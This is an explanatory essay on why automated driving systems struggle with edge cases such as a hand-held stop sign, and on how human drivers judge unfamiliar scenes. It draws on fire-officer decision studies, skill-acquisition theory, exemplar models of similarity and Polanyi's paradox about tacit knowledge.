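# Why human handling of unfamiliar driving situations is hard to reproduce in simulation and in learned driving systems

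## Edge cases in driving and the question they raise

An automated driving system is the combination of sensors and software that steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle in place of a person. Its most visible use is the robotaxi, a driverless car that carries passengers, such as those Waymo runs in the United States. Most driving is routine, and these systems cope with most of it. They have more trouble with situations nobody prepared them for, which engineers call edge cases. People meet edge cases too, but usually manage to handle them. It is not yet clear how they do this, or how far engineers can reproduce the ability in a car's software or in a simulated driver.

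Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, illustrates the difficulty with two scenes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). In the first, a pedestrian rests a hand on a stop sign's pole, which is fixed in the ground. A car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they intend to, and then drive on. In the second, the pole is loose and a road worker is holding it. The car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to the side that reads "slow". Both scenes consist of a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of them ordinary, but how long the car should wait depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

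Other clues can help, but none is dependable. The worker may not be wearing high-visibility clothing, as they should be, and the roadworks may be out of sight around a corner. A detailed map could show where the permanent signs stand, but maps contain errors and do not cover every road. Signs around schools add to the problem because a crossing guard's paddle means stop only when it is held out, and the sign on a school bus applies only when it is extended. Koopman also wonders how a car would classify a large stop sign printed on a student's T-shirt.

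A situation similar to the hand-held sign has already led to a recall. Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 after a collision at an intersection, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The car had followed an officer's directions, and then something briefly hid the officer from it.

### What counts as an edge case

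The term "edge case" comes from older engineering practice, where it meant an input at an extreme value or at the boundary between two behaviours, but driving researchers have broadened it. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defines an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention. "Rare" here means roughly that the situation will occur often enough across a whole fleet to be a problem but that the designers have not captured it. Koopman's *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026) instead defines an edge case as anything the system's training did not sufficiently address, regardless of whether a person would find it rare or extreme.

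So "edge case" can mean rare in the world, extreme, or under-represented in the training data. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, surveyed the literature and found no unified definition and no agreed threshold for rarity, partly because any threshold would depend on the system and where it operates. They also treat novelty as separate from rarity. Electric scooters were an edge case when they first appeared on the streets, but they soon stopped being rare.

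Two Waymo recalls show how far the meanings can come apart. A flooded lane on a fast road is extreme and, in most places, rare. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the American road safety regulator, Waymo acknowledged that its cars might slow for such a lane without stopping. A stopped school bus is neither extreme nor rare. Yet NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that Waymo cars which had stopped for a bus with flashing red lights would in some circumstances set off again too early. Tech Brew reported in 2026 that many people would not class the school-bus failures as edge cases at all, since the scene is so common. On Koopman's definition they plainly are. (He also accuses companies of using the term to play down embarrassing incidents.)

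Koopman's version has the advantage of looking at edge cases from the machine's side. He holds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by an automated vehicle shows that it met something on which it had too little training. He grants that some will object, and they have a point, because if every failure is an edge case by definition, calling a failure an edge case does not explain it. Outsiders cannot check how many school buses are in Waymo's training data. According to the school-bus filing, Waymo also designed features to keep its cars from impeding buses, so the cause could be something other than missing examples.

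Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, offer a definition that does not wait for a failure. Let *D* be the training set, *x* a new sensor reading such as a camera image, and *y* its correct label. The reading is a corner case (their term) if and only if

P_D(x, y) ≈ 0,

that is, if the training examples give almost no weight to that combination of reading and label. It follows that a case stops being a corner case once engineers add examples of it to the training set. The authors point out that an existing catalogue lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, while the automated systems that BMW and Daimler sell for hands-off motorway use operate only in traffic jams. For those systems the open road would be the oddity. The definition covers single sensor readings, however. It leaves for later work the risks that a driver must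 infer from what happened a moment ago or from general knowledge, such as the chance that a child will step out from between parked cars.

None of these definitions quite fits software that follows written rules, which can lack a rule for a situation just as a network can lack examples of it. To cover both kinds of system, an edge case can be defined as a situation that a driving system's makers did not prepare it for, because the situation is rare, extreme or missing from the system's rules or training data.

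### New objects, new events, new combinations

An edge case can be a new object. Koopman's example is an elephant on an American city street. Ed Olson, chief executive of the automated-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. The practical worry is often what the object would do to the car. Fraunhofer's *Where driverless cars still have some catching up to do* mentions an object on the road that could be an empty plastic bag or a heavy package.

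An edge case can also be a new event involving things that may themselves be familiar. Examples include earthquake damage to a road and a rolling police road block, in which officers hold back moving traffic on a highway. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (2026) includes an incident in which a Waymo tried to drive past a rolling road block.

The stop sign on the loose pole is a new combination of familiar things. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) divides such combinations into known objects in unusual places, like a tree in the middle of the street, and known objects in unusual numbers, like a demonstration. Koopman, Kane and Black describe a different kind of combination, in which an iced-over road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway occur together. Engineers expect each of those conditions, and the combination is an edge case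 only if it affects the system's behaviour in some new way. Some authors reserve "corner case" for combinations of this kind and "edge case" for a single condition at its extreme, though Rahmani and colleagues note that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably.

The icy road and the hand-held stop sign are hard in different ways. Ice, glare and traffic each make driving more difficult, but the sensible response to all of them is to slow down and leave more room. With the stop sign, a small change in how the parts of the scene relate to each other changes which action is correct. Koopman lists context that changes the required action as a separate kind of edge case, and thinks it is the hardest kind to cover completely. Even twenty features of a scene, each either present or absent, allow more than a million combinations.

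### The long tail and out-of-distribution situations

Ranking driving situations from most to least common and plotting how often each occurs would give a curve that falls steeply and then stays very low for a long way. That low stretch is called the long tail, and it contains many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Koopman compares it to a lottery. A person who bought a million Powerball tickets to learn what the game pays would probably win no prize of a million dollars or more, even though those are the prizes people care about. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile and just as important.

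In *WOD-E2E*, Waymo researchers Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs for difficult and unusual scenes. An automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then discarded some 70% of that, leaving around 0.03% of the total, or one mile in every 3,300. The filter relied mostly on categories Waymo had defined beforehand, such as construction zones, vehicles cutting in, and animals or furniture on the road. This rough estimate therefore reflects the difficulties Waymo had already identified more than those it had not.

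"Out-of-distribution" describes the same problem in terms of the training data. Machine learning adjusts a network's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The distribution of those examples is how often, if at all, each condition appears in them. A situation is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the training data. Koopman imagines examples that form two clusters, one from dry roads and one from wet roads. A damp road after rain falls between them, and the network may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road falls far outside both clusters, and the network has no basis for responding to it.

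Once engineers notice that their data lacks damp or frozen roads, they can send cars out to record them. Dry roads made slippery by spilled oil are harder to capture. Data collected on dry roads should in principle include them, but they are uncommon enough that in practice the sample is too small to catch them. The hand-held stop sign is a different problem because the person, the pole and the sign are all well within the training clusters, and only the relation between them is unfamiliar. Software that checked each object separately would not detect anything unusual.

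### Rule-based and learned driving systems

Engineers can write a car's driving behaviour as explicit instructions or train a system to produce it. A rule-based system chooses manoeuvres using conditions and numerical penalties that engineers have written. For example, one rule might make the car halt at the line if a stop sign governs its lane, then proceed when the junction is clear. The software also adds up the penalties for each possible path, such as those for passing close to an obstacle, braking hard or losing time, and selects the path with the lowest total. The stop-sign rule would let the car go too early in front of the road worker unless an engineer had written an exception.

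A learned driving policy is a network trained to map sensor data to a planned path or a control command. Nobody writes it a rule about stop signs, so if it learns to treat the fixed pole and the loose pole differently, that is because something in its training made the difference matter.

Driving systems also differ in how the software divides the work. A modular system splits driving into perception (what is around the car), prediction (what other road users will do next) and planning (what the car should do). An end-to-end system maps raw sensor data directly to driving actions. Xu and colleagues say modular systems are easier to interpret and debug, while end-to-end systems scale better and need fewer human labels for the intermediate steps. Koopman speculates that bad driving behavior is also harder to correct in end-to-end systems.

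In a modular driving system, the planning module may follow written rules or be a neural network, and almost every perception module is a neural network, as Schmidt and colleagues observe. A car with carefully written rules can therefore still fail because of a gap in its training data, since it can't apply a rule about yielding to a pedestrian it hasn't detected. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

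### What a driving simulator is for

A driving simulator is software that computes a virtual road, the vehicles and people on it, and what happens as they move. Many also compute what a car's cameras and other sensors would record. Companies use simulators to train and test driving systems. Nvidia sells simulation tools that carmakers can use to check a system before it goes on the road, but Yoshida notes in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* (2026) that the company mainly emphasizes supplying large amounts of training data.

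For training, a simulator can supply examples the real fleet never recorded, such as dangerous weather or broken traffic lights. For testing, it can put a car through a known rare event a thousand times without endangering anyone or waiting for it to happen. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that, for both uses, even a conceptually perfect simulation would not show developers which events to simulate. Finding those events still takes as many miles of observation on real roads as before, although human-driven cars can do much of the observing. Passing the same tests repeatedly doesn't prove much either, because a system debugged until it passes is free only of the faults those tests can find.

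A simulator also has to model the behaviour of the people around the car, including the pedestrian with a hand on the pole, the worker with the sign and the drivers queuing behind. Software controls all of them, so the question of human judgement applies to these simulated people as well as to the car under test.

### The two claims

Discussions of edge cases often rely on the claim that people, unlike automated drivers, handle unfamiliar scenes by resemblance. Judgement by resemblance means choosing an action because the present scene is like earlier ones in the respects that matter. For example, a driver who has never seen a worker with a sign on a loose pole may have seen a police officer directing traffic, and may treat the worker the same way.

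The claim that people often cope with unfamiliar situations is less controversial. The Fraunhofer article gives the example of a 50 mph sign between a freeway and its exit lane, which human drivers apply to the exit lane without having to work it out. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for automated vehicles, estimated that about 95% of the situations in which an automated vehicle crashes or gives up control are routine for humans. He said this in an interview for a news article that later reached the Oregon Legislature as testimony. The figure is not a measurement, but it is consistent with the school-bus failures.

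It is less certain why people can handle unfamiliar situations. Olson told Tech Brew that a sixteen-year-old fresh from driver's education can handle situations she has never seen because she can reason through them, which is different from recognizing a similarity to something familiar. Koopman credits people with a robust understanding of how the world works, and also with a simpler sense that something about a scene is not right. He once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down before he knew why. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he could not see and would have driven into. Recognition, reasoning or mere caution could each explain why he slowed down.

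The other claim is that a simulated driver can show such judgement only if somebody programmed it or a model learned it. The strength of this claim depends on what "learned" means. If it covers every effect of training, including practice in a simulator without human examples, the claim is hard to deny and rules out little. If it means copying recorded human drivers, the claim is much stronger and could be false.

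## How people judge an unfamiliar scene by its likeness to familiar ones

Koopman slowed for the dog before he knew why, and one story can't show what went on in his head. Psychologists have learned more from people who make fast decisions for a living and can describe them afterwards. One of the best-known studies is of fire officers, who, like drivers in an edge case, have little time and face a scene that doesn't exactly match any earlier one.

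### Recognition-primed decision

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers who had commanded crews at emergencies and averaged 23 years' experience. The officers described 32 incidents that had challenged them, nearly all of them fires. They first recounted each incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back over it with a timeline and asked what else the officer could have done at each point. They identified 156 decision points, which they defined as points where at least two courses of action existed.

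The researchers coded 127 of those points as cases where the officer recognized a familiar type of situation and responded in the usual way for that type. Officers consciously compared options at 18 points and had to invent an option at 11. About 78% of the decisions took less than a minute. The researchers had expected to hear about difficult choices but hardly ever did, because most officers did not feel they had made a choice.

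Klein and colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. An experienced person takes in the cues, the likely causes and the goal, and matches them to a familiar type of situation. The match gives the person expectations about what should happen next and a short list of actions, with the most typical first. In the simplest case, the person carries out the first action. One officer found flames climbing a laundry chute in an apartment building. He knew that the way to stop a fire in a vertical shaft is to hit it from above, so he sent a hose to the second floor. He did not think of evacuating the building until smoke from the eaves showed that the fire had reached the top floor.

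Sometimes the scene is unclear, and the person has to diagnose it before they can think of what to do. At a plastics factory, a fire officer aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke and waited for the smoke to turn whitish, as it should within a minute if the water is reaching the heart of the fire. It did not, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. His crew on the roof then reported that the roof felt spongy. He went up to check and ordered everyone off.

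In other cases the type of situation is clear, but the usual action might not work, so the person first imagines carrying it out. One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging face down from the supports of a highway sign. The standard harness straps on from the front, so he pictured his crew turning her over, saw that this would endanger everyone, and rejected it. A second standard device had the same fault. He then thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind, and told his crew to use it. This took less than a minute, and he never compared two options side by side.

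The rescue nearly failed because ladder belts are sized to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat. The woman slipped through hers and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realized only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Taking the first option that seems to work when imagined is fast, but people who do this may never think of a better one.

The study relies on what the officers remembered about their own thinking, in some cases years later. The researchers did not formally check whether two coders would classify the same decision in the same way, and they sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves. They did try to limit their own bias by asking first for signs of deliberation and looking for other explanations only when they found none. The study is therefore good evidence that the officers rarely compared options consciously, but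 weaker evidence about what they did instead.

Fire officers used recognition much less often at the most unfamiliar incident, a fire that burned for almost a week at an oil pumping station and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with. They made 10 of 22 decisions by recognition there, compared with 117 of 134 at the other incidents. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference, because the officers at the oil fire also had more time and often decided in groups.

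### How a driver moves from rules to seeing what to do

Klein's officers had spent decades learning what is typical. Stuart Dreyfus, an applied mathematician, and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, proposed a theory of how people develop this sense, and learning to drive is one of its main examples.

In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus (2004) says that a novice driver learns rules about things anyone can recognize without skill, such as shifting to second gear when the speedometer reaches ten. Following this rule on a hill can stall the car. An advanced beginner also listens to whether the engine is racing or straining, a distinction people learn from examples because no list of features captures it. Eventually the driver notices so many things that driving becomes exhausting. A competent driver copes by choosing what to attend to, such as the speed and not the gears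 on a curved off-ramp.

At the next stage, proficiency, the driver no longer has to decide what matters. Approaching a curve in the rain, a proficient driver feels that the car is going too fast, but still has to work out whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. An expert lifts off the accelerator and puts the right pressure on the brake without having to work it out. Dreyfus attributes this to the brain gradually dividing situations that once looked alike into smaller classes, each with its own response. A driver who had learned to divide stop signs this way would see a planted sign and a hand-held one as different situations from the start.

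The theory rests mostly on descriptions of what skill feels like, though Dreyfus reports one experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second, and he more than held his own. This suggests that a strong player can play well without much conscious analysis, but the experiment tested only one player, in a game whose rules never change.

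Dreyfus rejects the traditional view that skilled people calculate from rules and facts, but he accepts it for beginners and for "the expert facing an unfamiliar situation". Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, likewise say that a novel situation can make skilled people perform as they would at a lower stage. So although the theory is known for defending intuition, it predicts that an expert driver's response to a truly unfamiliar scene will be closer to what happened at the pumping station than to intuition.

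The theory also helps explain how the sixteen-year-old whom Ed Olson described copes with scenes she has never driven through. Rousse and Dreyfus point out that nobody gives learners a rule for telling a truck from a motorcycle, or for working out that what they see in a mirror is behind them. Learners already have those abilities when they start. A new driver is still learning to use a clutch, but she has had sixteen years of practice at understanding what other people are doing. How unfamiliar a scene is to her therefore depends on how much it resembles anything she knows, including things she learned outside a car.

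### The exemplar model

Robert Nosofsky, a psychologist at Indiana University, works with an exemplar model, in which a person classifies a new case by adding up its numerical similarity to remembered cases. *The generalized context model* (2012), a book chapter about the model, uses birds as an example. On this view, people judge whether a new animal is a bird by its likeness to the many particular birds they remember, not by a definition.

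Klein and colleagues asked fire officers specifically about earlier incidents and found only three decisions that drew on one, which seems to conflict with the idea that people judge an unfamiliar scene by its likeness to familiar ones. In one of the three, an officer saw a billboard near a burning roof, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. The researchers concluded that similar fires merge in memory into a prototype, a general picture of what such a fire is like.

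But the officers could have been drawing on hundreds of separate memories without noticing. Nosofsky (1988), in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, reanalysed an experiment in which people learned to sort descriptions of club members by age, education and marital status. The most typical member of each club never appeared during training, yet people later classified that member with the most confidence. When asked which descriptions they had seen before, they were surest about ones that had appeared often. Nosofsky reproduced both patterns from stored examples alone, using one adjustable number, although other researchers had taken them as evidence that people also store a prototype. A typical member can be classified most confidently without having been seen in training because it resembles many members that were. The rank correlation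 between Nosofsky's predictions and people's answers was 0.95 for classification and 0.94 for recognition.

In its general form, the model gives the similarity between a new scene *x* and a remembered scene *y* as

s(x, y) = exp(−c Σ w|x − y|).

The sum runs over the features of the scene. For each feature, |x − y| is the size of the difference between the two scenes, and the weight *w* is how much attention the person gives that feature. *c* sets how quickly similarity falls as differences grow. Two identical scenes have a similarity of 1. The chance that the person places the new scene in a category is its summed similarity to the remembered cases in that category, divided by its summed similarity to all remembered cases.

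Suppose a volunteer without a safety vest holds a stop sign on a loose pole. The driver remembers two scenes. In "fixed sign", a pedestrian without a vest has a hand on a pole fixed in the ground. In "road worker", a worker in a vest holds a loose one. The new scene differs from "fixed sign" only in the pole and from "road worker" only in the vest. If each difference counts as 1 and *c* is 3, the choice depends on the weights as follows.

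| Weight on pole | Weight on vest | Similarity to "fixed sign" | Similarity to "road worker" | Chance of choosing "road worker" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 14% |

A driver who attends mainly to the pole will usually wait for the volunteer's signal, but one who attends mainly to the volunteer's clothing will usually treat the volunteer as a pedestrian beside an ordinary stop sign and set off too early.

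How often the driver has seen each scene also matters. Most drivers have stopped at far more fixed signs than hand-held ones. If the driver remembers twenty "fixed sign" scenes for every "road worker" scene, the chance of choosing "road worker" drops from 86% to 23%, even with a weight of 0.8 on the pole. Raising *c* to 10 makes small differences count for more and increases the chance to about 95%. A driver therefore has to draw sharper distinctions to judge rare cases correctly than to judge common ones.

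These figures only illustrate how the formula works. Nobody has measured how much weight drivers give to poles and vests, and the experiments that Nosofsky reanalysed used simple material such as written descriptions and dot patterns.

### Which respects count

The volunteer and the memories are the same in every row of the table, so changing only the weights reverses the decision. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point more generally in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). He argued that any two things are alike in some respect, so calling them alike is uninformative, and that once the respect is specified, the word "alike" adds nothing. If Goodman is right, "she treated the volunteer like a road worker because the two scenes were similar" explains little, because the explanation lies in whatever made her attend to the pole.

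Exemplar theorists usually reply that people learn the weights, and with practice come to attend to the features that best separate the categories. That works well for practised categories but not for the volunteer. In the driver's memory every loose pole comes with a vest and every planted pole comes without one, so both features separate the two kinds of scene perfectly. The volunteer is the first case in which the choice between the features matters, and even a thousand earlier scenes would have given the driver no reason to prefer one.

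Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, accept that similarity explains little unless someone can say in which respects two things are similar, but they argue that the act of comparing helps determine those respects. In one of their experiments, which Goldstone et al. describe in a later survey, people listed the similarities and differences between pairs of drawings. When a drawing was ambiguous, people tended to interpret it in whatever way made it easier to compare with the other drawing, so the features they compared came partly from the comparison itself.

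If this carries over to the road, the scene a driver thinks of first could affect what they see. A driver who has just passed a "road work ahead" sign may see the volunteer as gripping the pole, while one who hasn't may see someone leaning on it. This makes judging by resemblance more flexible than matching a fixed list of features, but it also lets a driver settle on a wrong interpretation that seems to fit. *Respects for Similarity* therefore answers Goodman only in part, since a comparison can select the respects in which two scenes are alike without selecting the right ones. *The role of similarity in categorization* reaches a similarly modest conclusion, that similarity can at least partly explain many categories.

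### Likeness of relations

Dedre Gentner, who co-wrote *Respects for Similarity*, developed a theory of comparison called structure mapping. In this theory, people compare two scenes by lining up the relations within them and pairing the things that play the same role. *Splitting the Differences* (Markman and Gentner, 1993) distinguishes alignable differences, which are connected to this shared structure, from differences that are not.

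A police officer directing traffic with a raised hand looks quite unlike a volunteer with a sign, since the officer wears a uniform and has no pole. But in both scenes a person controls when the cars may go, and the drivers wait for that person's signal. The hand and the sign play the same role, so the difference between them is alignable. A van parked behind the officer has no counterpart in the volunteer's scene, and a driver can ignore it. The scene with the pedestrian at the planted sign has a person, a pole and a sign, as the volunteer's does, but the pedestrian does not control the traffic.

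Gentner notes that people in her studies often treated shared relations as more important than shared attributes of the objects. That preference would help a driver reach the right answer here. It would also explain how remembering a police officer can help a driver respond to a volunteer, which a count of matching objects would not explain.

Comparing scenes by their relations still requires some weighting, because any two scenes also share some relations. For instance, the pedestrian and the volunteer are both touching a pole. The driver needs some knowledge of what signs are for to see that controlling the sign matters more than touching it.

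### Knowing what things will do

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives several examples of such knowledge in The Next Web's *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2021). A driver will run over a torn paper bag but swerve around broken glass. A driver will stop for a dog but drive straight towards a flock of pigeons, expecting them to fly off, and might drive through a pile of snow but steer around a snowman.

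Drivers use what they know about objects to predict what will happen next, and that prediction determines which resemblances matter. A snowman in the road, for example, is made of the same material as a pile of snow but is shaped more like a person. A driver who considered only its material would hit it, while one who considered only its shape might stop and wait as if for a pedestrian. Steering around it makes sense to a driver who knows that snowmen don't move, that packed snow can be hard, and that somebody took the trouble to build this one.

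The same kind of knowledge can settle how much each feature should count in the stop-sign example. A loose pole lets the person holding it change which side of the sign drivers see, so the pole matters for judging when it is safe to go. A vest makes a worker easier to see but doesn't turn the sign, so the volunteer's missing vest matters much less, even though vests and loose poles have always appeared together in the driver's memory.

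Some of this knowledge comes very early. Mitchell reports that babies of two to five months show an awareness that a hidden object still exists. By eighteen months they can recognize when another person needs help. A driver who sees a ball bounce into the street and expects a child to follow is using knowledge of children and balls that has little to do with driving. It is hard to say how much experience a person brings to a new scene on the road, since hours at the wheel are only part of it.

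Driving experience seems to help people anticipate danger. In a hazard-perception test, people watch film taken from a driver's seat and press a button when they see danger developing. Experienced drivers generally respond sooner than novices, although some versions of the test do not show the difference. A quick response may mean that the driver saw the danger coming, or only that the driver is readier to call something dangerous. Some versions avoid this ambiguity by stopping the film just before the hazard develops and having viewers predict what will happen next. Even so, the clips contain hazards that the test's designers thought of, so a high score is better evidence of anticipating recognized dangers than of handling edge cases.

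### When intuition deserves trust

Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed that quick judgements can be trusted only if the environment contains reliable cues to what is going on and the person has had a good chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also say that expertise depends on immediate, accurate feedback and a predictable task.

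Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in newborn intensive care units who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they could not say how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. The nurses could do this because useful cues existed and they had seen enough sick babies to learn them. By contrast, experts who make long-term political forecasts do no better than untrained newspaper readers, because history is too complex to provide such cues.

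Ordinary driving meets both conditions fairly well. A driver who brakes too late or turns too sharply feels the result at once and can try again a few minutes later. Rare events don't allow this kind of practice. Many drivers will meet a flooded underpass only once or twice in their lives, which is not enough to learn what dangerously deep water looks like.

Feedback can also mislead. A driver who passes parked cars too fast will nearly always avoid an accident, because children rarely step out, and each safe trip makes the speed seem reasonable. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments where people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had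 predicted.

Professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their work and not others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and mention that weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. Drivers are probably similar. They get constant practice at working out what other people want, on foot as well as in cars, and other people quickly let them know when they get it wrong. Interpreting the volunteer with the sign relies mostly on this skill. Few drivers have had as much practice judging the grip of an oily road. If this is right, people should handle social edge cases better than physical ones, and the claim that people cope with the unfamiliar is too broad.

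People can get some of their practice by imagining situations. Kahneman and Klein suggest that an experienced fire commander, after years of thinking and talking about the work, has probably imagined many more fires than he has fought. Drivers do something similar when they hear about a crash and think about how they would have avoided it, but they never find out whether their plan would have worked.

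### Noticing that something is wrong

The exemplar formula gives an answer however strange the scene is, because it divides one sum by another and the chances always add up to 100%. Suppose the volunteer is also standing in deep floodwater, and this adds 1 to the weighted difference from each of the two memories. With *c* at 3, both similarities fall to about 5% of what they were. The chance of choosing "road worker" is still 86%, because both fell by the same proportion, but the total similarity has dropped from 0.64 to 0.03.

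In Nosofsky's model, people decide what a thing is by comparing its similarity to different categories. They decide whether they have seen it before from its total similarity to everything they remember, and it seems new if that total is below some threshold. A driver can therefore use the same memories to judge that the volunteer is most like a road worker and that the scene as a whole is strange. A driver who considered only the likeness to a road worker would wait for the signal and then drive into the water.

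One of Klein's officers made a decision of this second kind. He had led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the center of the fire, but it did not have the effect he expected. The house was also getting very hot and quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he reacted to the mismatch between the heat, the quiet and the effect of the water, which usually fit a familiar pattern in a house fire.

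The officer did not find the right category for the fire, but leaving was sensible on almost any explanation of what he had noticed. Slowing down is often a similarly sensible response for a driver who is unsure what is ahead, as it was for Koopman with the dog. It also gives the driver time for the calculation that Dreyfus says experts fall back on in unfamiliar situations. Choosing an action that is sensible under many explanations is a different skill from matching a scene to familiar ones, and a driver could be good at one and poor at the other.

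Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognize an anomaly as a mark of real expertise, but they are much less impressed by people's ability to tell their own good intuitions from their bad ones. The stop-sign example shows why a driver who can do the first may still fail at the second. Reversing the weights usually leads the driver to the wrong choice but leaves the total similarity at 0.64. The scene is equally familiar whether the driver chooses rightly or wrongly, so a sense of strangeness gives a driver who is wrong no more reason to slow down than one who is right.

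A driver whose threshold for treating a scene as strange is too high will miss warnings, but a threshold that is too low is also dangerous, because the driver keeps braking for things that don't matter. In 2021 Mitchell described self-driving cars that were liable to brake hard for obstacles no person would stop for, surprising the drivers behind them.

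## Why written rules run out

An engineer who wanted a car to respond correctly to the volunteer with the stop sign could ask experienced drivers what they look for and write down their answers, but people leave a lot out. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who coined the term "tacit knowledge", wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He used driving as one example and thought that no amount of schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill.

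### A forecast about driving

Economists later turned Polanyi's remark into a claim about computers. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to put them into code. Moving a windshield into place on an assembly line is routine by this definition. Most adults find driving through city traffic easy, but it is nonroutine because it takes visual and motor abilities that nobody could "at present" describe as programmable rules.

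This did not hold up for long as a forecast that computers would not drive. *RoboTruckers*, a draft book chapter on automation in trucking, recounts that Autor and colleagues thought truck driving was safe from automation. By 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne put the chance that it would be automated within two decades at about 79%. That was also a forecast, but driverless cars now carry passengers through city traffic.

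The reason behind the original forecast has held up better than the forecast itself. Engineers trained neural networks to perceive the road without finding a way to write down how people see it. Autor and colleagues had mentioned neural networks in a footnote, as a technology under development that had so far played little part in the spread of computers.

Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, named the problem Polanyi's paradox and described two ways round it. One is to simplify the environment until rules are enough. Ordinary cars depend on this, since they need smooth paved surfaces, which hardly exist in nature. Autor thought Google's self-driving car, the forerunner of Waymo's, depended on it too, and compared the car to "a train running on invisible tracks". It checked its sensor readings against a map on which people had marked the exact position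 of every road, signal and sign. It could brake for a pedestrian by itself. But if the scene differed from the fixed features on the map, for instance because a police officer was directing traffic in place of a light, the car signalled for its human operator to take over.

The other way is machine learning, which infers from examples the rules that people cannot state. Autor illustrates the need for it with a chair. A programmer might define a chair as something with legs, arms, a seat and a back, but some chairs have no back or no legs. If the definition makes those features optional, it also includes tables. A network can instead learn from many labelled pictures, but Autor gave a reason to doubt that pictures would be enough: people make chairs to sit on, and a picture may not show that purpose. A traffic cone looks a little like a chair, and seeing that it would make a bad seat takes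 some thought about human anatomy.

The economist Michael Piore, in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, calls Autor's conclusions premature and considers it an open question whether people could ever write tacit knowledge down. Even if they can't, engineers might find different rules that do the same job. Autor and colleagues pointed out that cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work without checking signatures or making polite conversation. A car's rules likewise don't have to describe how people drive, as long as the car drives acceptably.

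### The growing list of exceptions

Under the simple stop-sign rule, the car stops at the line and goes when the junction is clear. This makes it set off too early in front of the road worker with the loose pole, so the engineer adds an exception, and then several more.

| Exception | Category it relies on | Case the category does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| If a person is holding the sign, wait until it shows "slow" | Holding | A worker has stood the sign in a weighted base and keeps one hand on it |
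| If a crossing guard has lowered the paddle, ignore it | Lowered | The guard's arm droops while children are still crossing |
| If a school bus has folded its sign away, ignore it | Folded | The sign is halfway through swinging out |
| If the sign is a print on a backpack, ignore it | Print | A volunteer at a crash has painted a stop sign on cardboard |

The engineer could try to define each category with a measurement, but a precise rule can still be wrong. A paddle might count as lowered if the guard's arm is more than 45 degrees below horizontal. The car then doesn't stop for a tired guard whose arm sinks to 50 degrees. If the engineer allows a larger angle, the car stops for a guard who is walking home with the paddle swinging at her side.

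"Holding" is no easier to define. If it means having a hand on the pole, it includes the pedestrian at the planted sign. If the pole must also be loose, the software has to see the bottom of it, which a parked car may hide. In practice an engineer would probably collect pictures of held and planted signs, have people label them, and train a network to tell them apart. The rule would still be in writing, but "holding" would get its meaning from examples that people had labelled using the judgement nobody could write down.

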